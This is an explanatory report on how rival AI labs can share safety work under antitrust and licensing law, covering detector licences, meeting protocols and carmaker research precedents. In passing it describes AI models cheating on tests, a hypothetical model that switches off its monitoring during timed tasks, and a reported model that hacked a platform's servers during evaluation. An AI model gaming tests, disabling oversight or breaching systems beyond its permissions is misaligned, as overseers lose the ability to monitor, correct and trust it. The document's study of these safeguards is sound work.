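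A university, a research institute or a company that sells research services may agree to use the results only for further research. This exception does not help the labs much, because it only lets a partner give up using the results in products, and labs worried about capability spillover would want to limit further research too.

AI development also makes research and exploitation hard to separate. Lab B could agree not to use the detector to train its commercial assistant, but still use the detector to train a research model. B could learn from this which rewards work best, then build its own detector and train the assistant with the same settings.

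### Field-of-use restrictions

A field-of-use restriction is a licence term that limits a technology to stated uses. Its legal basis in the US is *General Talking Pictures v. Western Electric* (1938). The owners of patents on amplifiers had licensed a manufacturer to make and sell them for private use, such as in home radios. The manufacturer sold some to a company that supplied cinemas, and both knew that the licence did not cover the sale. The Supreme Court held that both had infringed the patents.

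The US Justice Department and the FTC accepted in their 2017 licensing guidelines that such limits can help competition. A patent owner may be more willing to license an invention if it can keep one use for itself, and some licensing is usually better for customers than none. The agencies said they would assess most licence restrictions under the rule of reason.

That argument is strongest when an owner licenses an invention to a company that could not have competed without it. Labs A and B might each have built a detector alone, so a limit they accept together could prevent competition between them.

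EU law is fairly permissive about field-of-use limits between research partners. Under the 2023 regulation, they do not count as limits on output or sales, or as territorial or customer restrictions. The wording of the limit still matters. "Do not use the detector to train a model" describes a technical use, but "do not use the detector in products for banks" is defined by the customer, so it may in effect be a customer restriction.

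If the labs license the detector to a third developer, the EU's technology-transfer rules may apply instead. The Commission adopted a new version on 16 April 2026, and it took effect on 1 May, according to the European Commission's *Technology licensing agreements* page. Cooley's *Europe’s New Tech-Licensing Rules* (2026) describes the reform as leaving the competition logic unchanged. Osborne Clarke's *EU updates Technology Transfer Block Exemption Regulation for fast-changing digital economy* (2026) reports that parties to existing licences have until 30 April 2027 to comply. The new guidance also covers data licensing, which matters if the third developer wants the examples used to train the detector.

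According to the law firm Steptoe, licence restrictions may raise concerns when they go beyond what is necessary to protect or exploit the technology. By that standard, a limit that keeps the detector accurate is easier to defend than one that stops a competitor's assistant from improving.

### A clause and five ways around it

The labs might start with a short clause:

> Each party may use the Detector and its outputs only to monitor and test AI models for attempts to game their tests. Neither party may use them to train a model.

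This bars Lab B from using the detector's score as a reward. But B has at least five other ways to improve its assistant:

- **Selection:** B trains 20 versions of the assistant, tests them all and sells the one with the fewest flags. It can say that it only ran tests.
- **Filtering:** B runs the detector over its training examples, deletes the flagged ones and trains on the rest. It can say that it only monitored the data.
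- **Retrying:** B builds the detector into its product and has the assistant try again whenever it raises a flag.
- **Imitation:** B has the detector label a million records and trains a classifier to give the same labels. This probably breaks the clause, but B can then train its assistant on the classifier's scores and say that it never used the detector's.
- **Repair by hand:** B's engineers read the flagged cases, notice that the assistant cheats when a program's tests are slow, and write training tasks to correct this.

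Retrying flagged tasks can improve a product considerably without any training. Suppose an assistant cheats on 10% of tasks, the detector catches 80% of the cheating without false alarms, and the assistant is equally likely to cheat on a second attempt. After one retry, customers receive cheating answers for 2.8% of tasks, made up of the 2% that the detector missed and 0.8% from second attempts.

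A longer clause deals with most of these:

> Only each party's testing staff may run the Detector. They may tell others whether a model passed and describe any failure that creates a safety risk. Neither party may use the Detector, its outputs or an imitation of it as a reward, to label or filter training data, to correct answers in a product, or to choose between versions of a model except by rejecting one that failed.

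This version still lets a lab hold back a dangerous model. Engineers could also use a good description of a failure to repair the model by hand. Banning such descriptions would prevent such repairs but remove much of the detector's safety value. The labs would also need to limit how many versions each could test.

The longer clause creates a problem under the EU exemption because it restricts research as well as commercial use. If the labs add an exception for further research, Lab B can again use the detector as a reward, as long as it calls the model experimental.

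### What researchers remember

The clause is easiest to apply to things that a lab can restrict access to, such as a set of 100,000 labelled records, which no researcher could memorise. But the project's most valuable result may be a finding that a researcher can easily remember, such as that models tend to cheat more when they can see the grading code.

Technology contracts sometimes include a residuals clause, which lets each side's staff use information they remember without notes, for any purpose. The partners do not have to argue about where an idea came from, and researchers can return to other work without fear of a lawsuit. For the detector, such a clause would protect the data but let both sides reuse the method. It would also favour the lab that sent its best product researchers to the meetings.

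Without the clause, Lab B would have trouble defending itself if Lab A sued over an idea, even if Lab B had discovered it alone, because that is hard to prove. A compromise is to allow the use of remembered information, except for methods on a short written list and anything staff deliberately memorised to get around the contract. The list also fits the EU definition of know-how, which must be secret, substantial and described fully enough to check that it is both. But the exemption's access rules still apply, so the list cannot stop partners from using the project's own results in further research.

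### Detecting a breach

Lab A cannot easily tell whether Lab B trained its model against the detector. If B's next model triggers fewer flags, B may have done that, or it may have used its own methods to make the model more honest.

One possible check is to give the detector a harmless quirk, such as flagging an unusual but innocent phrase. A model that B trained to avoid flags would learn to avoid the phrase too. If ordinary models use the phrase in 5% of suitable answers, the chance that one never uses it in 200 independent suitable answers is about 1 in 28,500. But B could find the quirk and remove it, and another model might avoid the phrase for an unrelated reason. The check would also miss an engineer who reused an idea from memory.

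Counting how often each lab uses the detector may work better. Testing ten models on 5,000 tasks each takes 50,000 checks, while a reinforcement learning run with 1,000 rounds of 1,000 answers takes a million. If a third party runs the detector for both labs, it can set a limit between those numbers. This would stop B from using the detector directly as a reward, but B could still use fewer checks to filter data or train an imitation of it.

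Lab A might also want to inspect B's training records. Those would show A what its competitor is building, so an outside auditor should do the inspection and report only whether B broke the clause.

Even if the auditor finds a breach, Lab A may not be able to enforce the clause. VBB notes that EU competition authorities have investigated very few research agreements, but that a company in a contract dispute can use competition law to avoid a term it agreed to. Lab B could admit that it trained on the detector and argue that the ban was too broad to be valid.

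### Sharing improvements

Suppose Lab B later retrains the detector to catch a new kind of cheating. A licence-back term would require B to let Lab A use the improved version. The safety argument for such a term is strong because a weakness B found may also exist in A's models. Without the term, the lab with more money could end up with the only good detector.

The term also gives B less reason to make improvements. If B spends $5 million on the new version, it has to give that version to A for free, so A gets the same benefit. The term also keeps information flowing between the labs after the project ends. B's improvement may rely on examples from an unreleased assistant, which could reveal what the assistant can do.

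A non-exclusive licence, under which B can keep using its improvement and license it to others, harms competition less than a duty to hand over ownership. The 2017 US guidelines called both kinds of term grantbacks, assessed them under the rule of reason, and treated non-exclusive ones more favourably. The EU's 2014 technology-transfer regulation did not exempt duties to assign improvements to the licensor or to give it an exclusive licence. The labs could limit any duty to share improvements to new versions of the detector, end it after two or three years, and allow a reasonable fee. B could also give A the retrained detector without the examples used to retrain it.

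### Patents, secrets, data and models

The labs can use several kinds of legal right to support a limit on the detector, and each has a different weakness.

| Legal right | What it can control | Main weakness for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | Use of the patented method, even by someone who invented it independently, generally for up to 20 years from filing | The patent publishes the method, and its use inside a private training run is hard to detect |
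| Trade secret | Use and disclosure by people who received the information in confidence | It does not stop independent discovery, and protection ends once the secret is public |
| Data licence | What a partner does with labelled records | It may not bind outsiders who obtain the data, and a trained model rarely shows which data went into it |
| Model licence | Use of the detector's weights, and of imitations if the terms include them | An assistant trained on its scores contains no part of the detector |

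Some published models already come with use limits. Meta's 2023 licence for Llama 2 barred people from using the model or its outputs to improve other large language models. The licence for BLOOM, a language model released in 2022 by the research project BigScience, also applied its use limits to derived models, including any model trained on BLOOM's outputs to perform similarly.

Similar wording would cover Lab B's imitation of the detector. It would probably not cover B's coding assistant, because the assistant learns to satisfy the detector rather than imitate it. The labs would need a separate ban on using the detector's scores in training, like the one in the longer clause.

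Combining trade secret protection with a model licence, and having a third party run the model, probably works best for the detector. A patent is a poor fit because it would require publishing the method, which would help a developer design a model that evades the detector.

### When a limit on use divides the market

Limits meant to contain spillover can also weaken competition. Suppose an agreement lets Lab A use the detector to train only coding assistants, and Lab B only medical ones. If the detector greatly improves both kinds of assistant, each lab may give up on the other's market. US courts could then treat the restriction as market division, which is illegal per se, even if the labs call it a licence.

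The labs would have a better defence if the clause limited only the use of the detector. Lab B should remain free to sell a coding assistant and to build another detector for it or buy one from someone else, though this freedom helps little if no substitute exists. The labs should also have a reason for the split other than avoiding competition with each other, for instance that only B has the medical staff to check the detector's mistakes in medicine.

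The EU exemption allows more, although two leading labs may exceed its market-share limit. Partners below the limit can divide fields of use and, while they exploit the results jointly, restrict each other's sales of competing products.

A rule that neither lab may train on the detector prevents both from using it to offer customers a more honest assistant, though it does not assign either lab a market. If one lab would otherwise have offered such an assistant, the rule weakens competition on quality. The Commission can also withdraw the exemption if the partners have no objectively valid reason for failing to exploit their results commercially. Keeping the detector reliable as a test could be such a reason, if the labs have evidence that training on it makes it less reliable. The rule is easier to defend if it lets both labs train on their own detectors and ends when they stop using the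 shared one as a test.

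## Running joint research: agendas, attendance and information barriers

A licence can limit how two labs use a shared detector, but it does not control what their researchers tell each other. Competitors who work together therefore often adopt a compliance protocol, a set of rules about who meets, what they discuss and what records they keep.

The Frontier Model Forum has published little about how its meetings work. Open-source software groups, some of which also run AI projects, have published clearer rules for theirs. Their members compete with one another but give away the software they write together, so the rules mostly bar discussion of prices and business plans. Labs that test unreleased models also have technical secrets to protect.

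### Purpose and agenda

The protocol starts with a written purpose that helps researchers judge which subjects belong in the project. An example is "comparing tests of whether a model can break into a computer network"; "advancing AI safety" would be too broad because it would allow almost anything. The Linux Foundation's *Antitrust Policy* requires participants to understand the "purposes and authority" of each group they join.

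The same document should record what the partners remain free to do. Another open-source group, the OpenInfra Foundation, states in its antitrust policy (*Appendix 9*) that members may make competing products, join competing organisations and decide whether to use what the foundation develops. A similar statement in a safety project would make it harder for Lab A to object when Lab B builds a better test of its own.

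Each lab's lawyer then reviews the agenda and slides, because information can't be taken back once a competitor has seen it. Linux Foundation members must consult "their respective counsel" on antitrust questions about meetings. A technical reviewer should read the slides too, because a lawyer will notice a launch date but may not recognise that one line in a chart reveals a valuable training method.

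### Who attends

The researcher who knows most about getting a model to break into a network may also be training the lab's next coding assistant. Sending that researcher to a joint project makes the project more likely to find a dangerous flaw, but it also makes the lab more likely to learn something commercially useful.

Labs can easily leave sales staff and product managers out of joint research meetings because they add little to the research. They could also do the most harm with a rival's plans, because they help decide what their own lab releases and when.

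In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, recommends that the agencies accept joint AI research if firewalls and other safeguards cover any exchange of sensitive information "unrelated to the project". A firewall is a rule that keeps information from certain staff. That wording omits the hardest case, which is information that is both commercially sensitive and related to the project, such as a training method that caused a dangerous failure.

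Labs could handle that case in at least four ways.

A lab can set up a separate team that does the joint work and no product training. Suppose 12 people at Lab B understand network attacks well, and nine of them also train products. Only the other three could join the team. A large lab can hire more people, but a start-up with four researchers probably cannot take part. The separated researchers also gradually know less about how their own lab trains its models. When they find a weakness, someone has to tell the people who can repair it. A designated safety engineer could pass on a description of the failure and a test for it, while withholding the other lab's account of its training.

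A cooling-off period, which lets researchers return to product work after a gap, suits a single short project. If meetings were quarterly and the gap were six months, anyone who attended every meeting would never be free to return, and the lab would in effect have a separate team. Cooling off also protects plans better than methods, because a release date loses its value once the model is out, while a good training method may stay useful for years. During the gap, the lab cannot use some of its best people where it wants them, and they may refuse to volunteer.

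If a third party, such as a university or an independent evaluator, hosts the research, each lab explains its methods to the host rather than to its competitor, so product researchers can take part. The host can also test unreleased models. Felstead warns that a competitor with direct access to these models might infer market-sensitive information. But researchers often work out why two results differ by questioning each other, and doing so through a host is slow. The host needs its own experts and secure computers. Its staff will know both labs' secrets, so it needs a rule about when they can take a job at either lab. A host also provides no antitrust protection if the labs use it to tell each other their release dates. Antitrust lawyers call an agreement that competitors reach through an intermediary a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

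Staged disclosure means revealing a finding in steps. Lab A might first tell Lab B that models with access to a browser can steal saved passwords. If B cannot reproduce the problem, A sends the exact prompts. If B still cannot find the cause, the lawyers consider letting two named researchers see the relevant training details. Most warnings would never reach the last step. However, the first description may be too vague for B to recognise the problem, and if each step takes a week, a full explanation takes three. The lawyers can reduce the delay by approving the first step in advance for any serious danger, so that a researcher could call a counterpart the same day.

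For a long project between large labs, the best arrangement is probably a small separate team and staged disclosure, with a host for tests of unreleased models. Small labs may have to rely on the host for everything.

Attendance rules can also keep out too many companies. Just Security notes that SpaceXAI and smaller developers do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Abbott would deny safe-harbour protection to access rules that exclude companies without a technical or investment-based justification. A lab can reasonably require recipients to have secure computers before it shares attack methods, but a rule admitting only the five largest developers would be harder to defend.

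### During and after the meeting

An agenda from LF Networking, a Linux Foundation group for network software, starts with the recording and the antitrust policy, before a project on sharing AI data and models. The Confidential Computing Consortium, which works on protecting data while computers process it, reminds attendees in a notice that they are meeting competitors and must keep to the agenda. This reminder makes it easier for a junior researcher to interrupt a senior one who strays from the agenda.

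If someone raises a prohibited subject, Linux Foundation Europe requires participants to protest, leave if the discussion continues, and have the protest "noted in the minutes". A person who stays and says nothing may later look like a party to whatever the others agreed. A person who leaves still knows what they heard, so they should also tell their lab's lawyer, who may need to keep them out of related product decisions.

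The Linux Foundation applies its rules to meetings, conference calls and "other forums for exchange of information". For AI labs, that would include shared chat channels, where researchers are more likely to go off topic and no lawyer is present.

Participants must also insist on accurate minutes, which everyone receives. Minutes give a lawful project evidence of what it did, and they discourage anyone from later inventing a promise. They should list who came, what they discussed, what they decided and who objected. They should refer to a secret method by its document number, because a description would reveal the method to everyone who receives the minutes. A recording is more complete, but it also preserves every accidental disclosure.

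Abbott suggests protecting documents with access controls and clean rooms, which are restricted workspaces where approved people can analyse data without taking it away. A log of who opened each file also helps if one lab later accuses the other of misusing a file. These controls make research less convenient, because a researcher who wants to run a shared attack against a new model has to bring the model to the clean room or get permission to take the attack out.

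The last step is to review the project whenever it changes. Joint projects tend to move gradually from their stated purpose towards subjects on which the partners compete, which is called scope drift. Two labs that begin by comparing test scores may start comparing fixes, and then the training runs that produced those fixes, without any single step looking like a new project.

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, files notices under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act when its membership changes. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) listed members that had withdrawn and stated that nothing else had changed in the group's membership or "planned activity". Preparing these notices gives lawyers a regular reason to check whether the work has changed. But this will not catch gradual changes that still fit a broad description of the activity, so two labs should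 also review the work before each new generation of models and whenever someone proposes to train on the results.

### A one-day meeting

Suppose Labs A and B want to meet for a day to compare tests of whether a model can break into a company's network. Their staff propose eight agenda items, and the lawyers sort them.

| Time | Item | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Published test results for models already on sale | Safe | Anyone can read them |
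| 9:45 | A common form for reporting test failures | Safe | It does not change what a model can do, and each lab can decide whether to use it |
| 10:30 | Keeping a model inside the practice network | Safe | It protects outsiders and does little to improve a product |
| 11:15 | The tools, prompts and number of attempts used in tests | Needs review | The same methods can improve a coding assistant |
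| 1:00 | Report on a model that switched off its monitoring | Needs review | The draft reveals how Lab A trained the model |
| 2:00 | The test score at which a model counts as dangerous | Needs review | A promise to hold back models above that score would limit output |
| 3:00 | The release date of Lab A's next model | Forbidden | Lab B could plan its own releases around it |
| 3:30 | Which lab should specialise in security products and which in coding assistants | Forbidden | It would divide the market |

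The 10:30 item is probably the most urgent of the safe ones. Just Security cites an incident in which an OpenAI model, during an evaluation, hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

For the 11:15 item, the lawyers could allow methods that researchers have already published and send the rest to a third-party host.

The monitoring report is harder. Lab A's draft might read:

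> In 14 of 200 runs, the model switched off the program that was recording its actions. This happened only on tasks with a time limit. It began when we raised the share of timed coding tasks in training from 10% to 30% and added a bonus for each minute saved. These changes also raised our coding score by six points.

The first two sentences let Lab B look for the same behaviour, and the last two give it a way to improve its coding assistant. Deleting the last two would withhold that method, but it would also remove the best clue to the cause, which B would need if it is about to make the same change to its own training. A compromise is to replace them with "Rewarding speed may contribute", leaving out the proportions, the size of the bonus and the coding score. If B then finds the problem and cannot fix it, the labs can consider disclosing more. A more cautious lawyer might also remove the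 hint about speed.

The labs can discuss what a test score means without promising to act on it. Each should decide alone whether to release a model. The labs should also consider publishing the score they settle on, because it may become a standard for developers who did not take part in the discussion. Yildirim reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, has accused the largest labs of seeking permission to "dictate the terms for everyone else".

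Lab A may have an innocent reason to mention its release date, since testers need to know how long they have. It can instead give them a deadline for the test results, or book time with the host privately.

Felstead warns that even an implicit understanding to specialise can be suspect, and gives the example of one lab taking business customers while the other takes consumers. The division of products is similar, though it might seem a sensible way to avoid duplicated work. The labs could still divide the work of writing tests, as long as each remained free to write other tests and to sell what it liked.

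With the forbidden items gone, the meeting ends at three.

### How cautious companies are

Some employees of leading developers told Just Security off the record that their companies' lawyers are a central reason labs do not collaborate more. A 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Just Security, predicted that "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would allow little communication between ordinary employees without guidance or a safe harbour. Anthropic asked the US government for such guidance that year. An article in Lawfare argues that the mere perception of a threat from enforcers can stop a cautious company.

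The labs' known conduct is consistent with this. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released models, which Felstead considers a potential shortfall. Testing before release could find a danger before customers are exposed to it. But a company also has ordinary commercial reasons to keep an unreleased model from its main competitor, so the choice of models is weak evidence about antitrust law.

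Most of these accounts come from developers, some of whom would like an exemption, or from people who advocate one. Felstead, the Just Security article and the Lawfare article all favour legal protection for safety work. Outsiders cannot check off-the-record remarks, and "the lawyers won't let us" is a convenient excuse for a company that does not want to help a rival. The Just Security article acknowledges that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation.

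Some evidence that antitrust concerns discourage cooperation comes from people with less at stake. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one expert who opposed an antitrust exemption still accepted that the lack of one "risks chilling procompetitive conduct".

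Fear of antitrust law has not, however, stopped the largest labs from talking. Claims Journal reported in September 2026 on joint safety work by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The labs' caution is probably real, but the evidence does not establish how freely their researchers can talk or how much cooperation the caution prevents.

### Working without an exemption

Hanley and Rao oppose the exemption. In October 2026 they proposed that AI companies hold structured safety talks instead, as a temporary arrangement "until real leadership arrives in Washington". They think labs can discuss safety before Congress changes antitrust law.

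Miller, of the law firm Vinson & Elkins, points to existing legal routes, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight. PYMNTS's *Competitor Collaborations In the Age of AI* (2026) discusses practical guardrails in terms of ancillary restraints, which are limits that a legitimate joint project reasonably needs. A rule that keeps product staff away from shared attack files could qualify, but one that stops them from working with any other lab probably could not.

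One of the Chamber's experts who favoured business review letters also suggested FTC advisory opinions, and asked for "prompt (!)" replies. Labs could avoid waiting for a reply in an emergency by submitting a standing protocol in advance, setting out the attendance rules and the stages of disclosure. The agencies would review the procedure, and researchers could then use it for later warnings without asking again, though a favourable reply would cover only what the labs had described.

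## Carmakers' joint safety research: USCAR and the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership

Rival carmakers in the US have done joint research for more than thirty years, and some of it improved the cars they sell. Two of their ventures are useful precedents for AI labs. Chrysler, Ford and General Motors (GM) founded the United States Council for Automotive Research (USCAR) in 1992 to coordinate research on subjects such as batteries and materials. Ford and GM formed the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership (CAMP) in 1995 to develop tests and common technology for systems that prevent crashes.

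### What "precompetitive" meant

Both ventures describe their work as precompetitive, which roughly means research that companies do together before they compete on the resulting products. The US research act does not use that word in its list of protected activities, so the companies had to decide what counted as precompetitive. According to Killgoar (2001), in *Industrial Research and Development Collaborations*, engineers at the three Detroit companies settled on technologies that did not affect which car a customer bought, and on research that benefited society, such as reducing pollution or protecting people in crashes.

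Cigarette lighters were an easy case for cooperation because they probably never affected anyone's choice of car. The three companies had been using about 20 designs. They agreed on two or three common ones, which made the parts cheaper and better.

Safety research is harder to call precompetitive, because many buyers care about safety, but the companies included it for its value to society. Killgoar reports that partners had trouble working out where their research crossed into competitive areas and which background information they could share.

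The U.S. Department of Transportation's *IVI Governance Structure* (1999) defined precompetitive vehicle research by time, as work within five to ten years of deployment, but some of the research was closer to market. A CAMP project on digital maps that began in 2001 covered warnings about sharp bends and stop signs that the partners thought feasible by 2004 to 2006.

### Batteries, materials and air bags

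USCAR now has more than fifty teams of experts from Ford, GM and Stellantis, which owns Chrysler. It also has separate subsidiaries for batteries and materials. Each member company has representatives at every level of USCAR's leadership.

The companies' first joint project, in 1988, was on composite materials for car parts. In the Los Angeles Times article *Big 3 U.S. Auto Firms Team Up on Key Projects*, a Ford engineer said that when the three companies compared their work, they realised "we were all doing the same things". Combining the work saved money, but it could have left customers with one research effort instead of three.

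Some of the joint research reached products. USCAR's *Power of Automotive Collaboration* (2010) describes how its battery consortium wrote test standards and paid suppliers to develop nickel-metal hydride batteries, which Ford used in its 2004 Escape Hybrid. GM and Chrysler later sold hybrids with the same type of battery. Joint work on magnesium parts led to an engine cradle in the 2006 Chevrolet Corvette that was 34% lighter than an aluminium one. The brochure is promotional, and it is hard to check its claim that the research contributed to every hybrid then on the road, including foreign ones.

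USCAR does its research before the carmakers develop their products, and each company decides separately what to put into production. But the companies did not try to keep the results from their product teams. Killgoar recommended involving each company's design and manufacturing staff early, so that the company could use the results to gain a competitive advantage. An AI lab that separates its joint researchers from product training is trying to prevent much the same use of joint results.

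The Los Angeles Times reported that USCAR's three member companies had turned foreign carmakers away from the battery consortium and wanted to delay foreign access to its federally funded technology by up to five years.

The scope of a safety project also drifted towards a feature that carmakers could sell, but the partners disclosed the change. The three companies notified the antitrust agencies of a partnership on occupant safety in 1992. In December 1996 GM notified the agencies that the partners would also work on "smart" air bags, according to the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (1997). The partners planned to study how air bags injured people who were sitting out of position, help the government write standards and research possible designs.

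### A separate group for each project

CAMP brings together different companies for each project. Two early reports, Deering's *Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership Annual Report* (2002) and Shulman and Deering's *Second Annual Report of the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership* (2004), describe four projects.

| Project | Companies | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning | Ford and GM | Find out when drivers need a warning that they are about to hit the car ahead |
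| Driver workload | Ford, GM, Nissan and Toyota | Measure how much tasks such as tuning a radio distract drivers |
| Digital maps | DaimlerChrysler, Ford, GM, Toyota and the map supplier Navigation Technologies | Test whether better maps could support driver warnings |
| Vehicle communications | BMW, DaimlerChrysler, Ford, GM, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen | Identify safety uses for radio messages between vehicles |

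The first three projects had a budget of about $21 million over 42 months, and the federal government paid 65% of it. The fourth project raised the total budget to $25.2 million. The Transportation Department opened membership to any registered carmaker that would contribute substantial funds.

Staff from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, took part in a pilot study for the driver workload project and critiqued its equipment and procedures. The pilot exposed basic problems with the experiment, and CAMP stopped collecting data in October 2002 to redesign it.

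Later groups also made separate antitrust filings. The fifth Vehicle Safety Communications consortium notified the agencies on 3 December 2014 (Department of Justice, 2014), and the fourth made its own filing with the Department of Justice on the same day.

### Warnings between cars

From December 2006 to December 2009, Ford, GM, Honda, Mercedes-Benz and Toyota tested whether cars could prevent crashes by exchanging radio messages. *Vehicle Safety Communications* (Ahmed-Zaid, Bai and colleagues, 2011) describes the system. Each car found its position by satellite and broadcast it about ten times a second, along with data such as its heading and braking. A computer in a nearby car compared those messages with its own car's movement and warned the driver of danger.

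A radar sensor may not have a clear view of a stopped vehicle until the car ahead suddenly changes lanes. A radio message from the stopped vehicle can arrive earlier. In six tests that compared the two technologies, the engineers found that radio and positioning could overcome several known limits of radar.

The carmakers chose six kinds of warning:

- hard braking ahead
- a likely collision with the car in front
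- a vehicle in the blind spot or approaching in the next lane
- oncoming traffic during overtaking
- crossing traffic at a junction
- a nearby car losing control

They wrote 33 test procedures. The system was supposed to warn the driver in 22 and stay silent in the other 11. In one procedure, a test car followed a second car towards a third that had stopped. NHTSA and the Volpe Center, a research centre in the Transportation Department, agreed the plan before the carmakers ran the tests at an Ohio track in June 2009.

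To pass a warning test, the system generally had to succeed in at least six of eight runs or eight of ten. It passed all 22 warning tests and gave no warnings in the 26 runs where it should not have warned. The evidence on false alarms is weak because nine of the 11 false-alarm procedures had only two runs each. A system that gave a false alarm in 30% of runs would have a 49% chance of giving none in two runs. Each carmaker also evaluated the results for the warnings it was responsible for.

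The engineers tested whether warnings came at a consistent moment, but did not try to find the best moment. They left the design of the driver's display and sounds out of the project, and built only a basic display for their own use. Carmakers could therefore still compete on how the system felt to use.

The carmakers had to share more technical detail than a message format. To tell which lane a car was in, the system needed to be accurate to within 1.5 metres. Relative positions were accurate enough when two cars used the same type of satellite receiver, but with different receivers the error was sometimes 3 to 4 metres. The engineers also tested up to 60 radios together and found that messages got through more reliably on a channel reserved for safety than when the radios switched between channels. Their message format became part of a public engineering standard.

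The Transportation Department then tried the technology on public roads. Its pilot in 2012 and 2013 used about 2,800 vehicles, and an independent evaluation studied driving by 127 participants, according to Safe Home Alabama's *NHTSA Light-Vehicle Safety Evaluation* (2015). NHTSA projected that two applications, for left turns and junctions, could save up to 1,083 lives a year (Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Promotes Two Connected-Car Technologies to Prevent Crashes* (2014)), though this figure was not a result of the pilot.

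### What kept the work within bounds

The carmakers kept some product design separate. They left the driver's display out of the radio project, and in the maps project each carmaker built its own demonstration. But they shared more than test methods. The radio project's members reviewed the prototype software for the warnings, and in the collision-warning project Ford and GM jointly studied when to warn a driver. They found that drivers closing quickly on another car could sometimes wait longer to steer away than to brake. That finding is useful for product design, because a warning timed only for braking might annoy drivers who planned to steer.

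The radio project had written objectives and a fixed end date, but those limits applied only to that project, and CAMP could start another on a more commercial subject. According to CAMP's *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Final Report* (2023), a consortium worked in 2014 and 2015 on cruise control that communicates with other vehicles. Such a feature is easier to advertise as a convenience than the radio project's work.

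The carmakers published a lot. Ahmed-Zaid and colleagues list 23 public reports, presentations and other items from the radio project, and their final report has three volumes of technical appendices. But not all of CAMP's work was meant for the public. Slides from a later radio project, dated 2019, are labeled "Proprietary" (CAMP (2020)).

The government's involvement is also well documented, but NHTSA regulates vehicle safety, not competition. The agency wanted the technology to succeed and was considering whether to require it. Its staff could judge whether a test was sound, but they might not have noticed if two carmakers had quietly agreed to delay a feature.

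The claim that these limits prevented collusion is only an inference. There appears to be no reported antitrust case against USCAR or CAMP, but that could have other explanations. Ventures that notify the agencies face limited damages, which makes suing them less attractive. Enforcers may also hesitate to challenge research that another part of the government funds, and a secret agreement would not appear in a technical report. The US smog case and the EU diesel emissions case show that joint research in this industry can be harmful.

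### How far the precedent fits AI

The limits on the radio project would work less well for many AI projects.

| Limit | Carmakers | AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing tests | The tests checked whether a car gave reliable warnings | A test for dangerous capabilities may include methods that also improve a product |
| Sharing an interface | Cars could not exchange warnings without a common message format | Common incident forms help, but a lab's model works without them |
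| Keeping products separate | Each carmaker could design its own display | One training run can make a model both safer and more capable |
| Fixing the scope | Six warnings were enough for a three-year project | New models may make a test too easy within months |
| Publishing results | Other carmakers and suppliers could use them | Attack methods could also help criminals |
| Involving government | Officials paid for research and agreed the test plan | A government AI institute could do the same, but would need access to sensitive models |

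The biggest difference is how widely a partner can use what it learns. A crash-warning test does not make an engine more powerful, and the finding about steering helps with only one feature of a car, but methods for testing a model's hacking ability can also improve a coding assistant.

The carmakers also had less reason to keep the shared technology to themselves. If 10% of cars have compatible radios and cars meet at random, both cars will have one in only 1% of encounters, rising to 25% if half of cars have them. A carmaker that refused to share its message format would therefore have had a nearly useless warning system, whereas an AI lab that keeps a better training method secret gets the full benefit immediately.

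Some AI safety work resembles the radio project. A common incident form or a shared way of matching suspicious prompts becomes more useful as more labs adopt it, and neither improves a model much. The carmakers' approach of agreeing on a public standard and competing on everything else suits this kind of work well.

The battery research is a better precedent for dual-use techniques, because the US government supported it even though it was always likely to improve products. AI labs could use it to argue that joint research can have commercial value, as long as each lab decides separately how to use the results. They could also copy USCAR's practice of paying suppliers to develop technology, for instance by funding an independent company to build testing tools and sell them to any developer.

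That argument applies less well to AI labs, because a battery is one part of a car, while reasoning and coding are much of what the labs sell. The Detroit companies also faced strong Japanese competitors outside the venture. A project that included most of the leading AI labs would leave fewer rivals to try a different approach, although Chinese developers would provide some competition.

Eleven carmakers now share safety data without seeing one another's records. Through a partnership called PARTS, they and NHTSA send data to MITRE, an independent non-profit. *PARTS partnering to advance traffic safety* (MITRE, 2025) explains that the non-profit combines the data and gives the partners only anonymous, aggregate results. NHTSA reported one finding from the partnership that linked automatic emergency braking to about 50% fewer front-to-rear crashes.

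AI labs could report incidents in the same way, but there may be too few labs for an average to hide each one's figures. Suppose two labs run the same number of tests and a third party reports an average failure rate of 6%. If Lab A's own rate is 4%, it can work out that Lab B's is 8%. With eleven labs, Lab A could calculate only the average of the other ten.

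## How enforcers prove that a joint venture crossed the line

The Detroit carmakers' joint research programme on smog ended in an antitrust suit, decades before they founded USCAR. Exhaust fumes caused about 60% of US air pollution, and Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy* reported that the federal government had encouraged carmakers to develop controls together. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. The department alleged that they had conspired from 1953 to 1969 to delay pollution controls, according to The Pop History Dig's *History of smog*. The companies denied the allegation.

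### The smog case

On 1 July 1955 the companies signed a cross-licence that let them use one another's patents on pollution controls and required them to exchange all their technical data on these controls through a committee of the trade association. *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1973), a later ruling in related private suits, describes a more troubling agreement not to publish development data or offer a finished device to the public unless all the companies consented.

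Suppose Ford had invented a cheap device in 1958. It would have had to share the data with General Motors, which could then have stopped Ford from selling the device. Ford had less reason to pay for the research because it would have gained little by inventing the device early. The companies could have exchanged patents without this veto, and the court said in its 1973 ruling that the cross-licence "itself creates no illegality".

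In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, the government charged carmakers with eliminating competition to research, develop, make and install pollution controls, and competition to buy patents from outsiders. Some of the alleged delays concerned a simple valve that returns fumes leaking past an engine's pistons to be burnt. The private plaintiffs said the companies could have fitted it by the 1960 model year, but waited until 1961 in California and 1963 elsewhere in the country.

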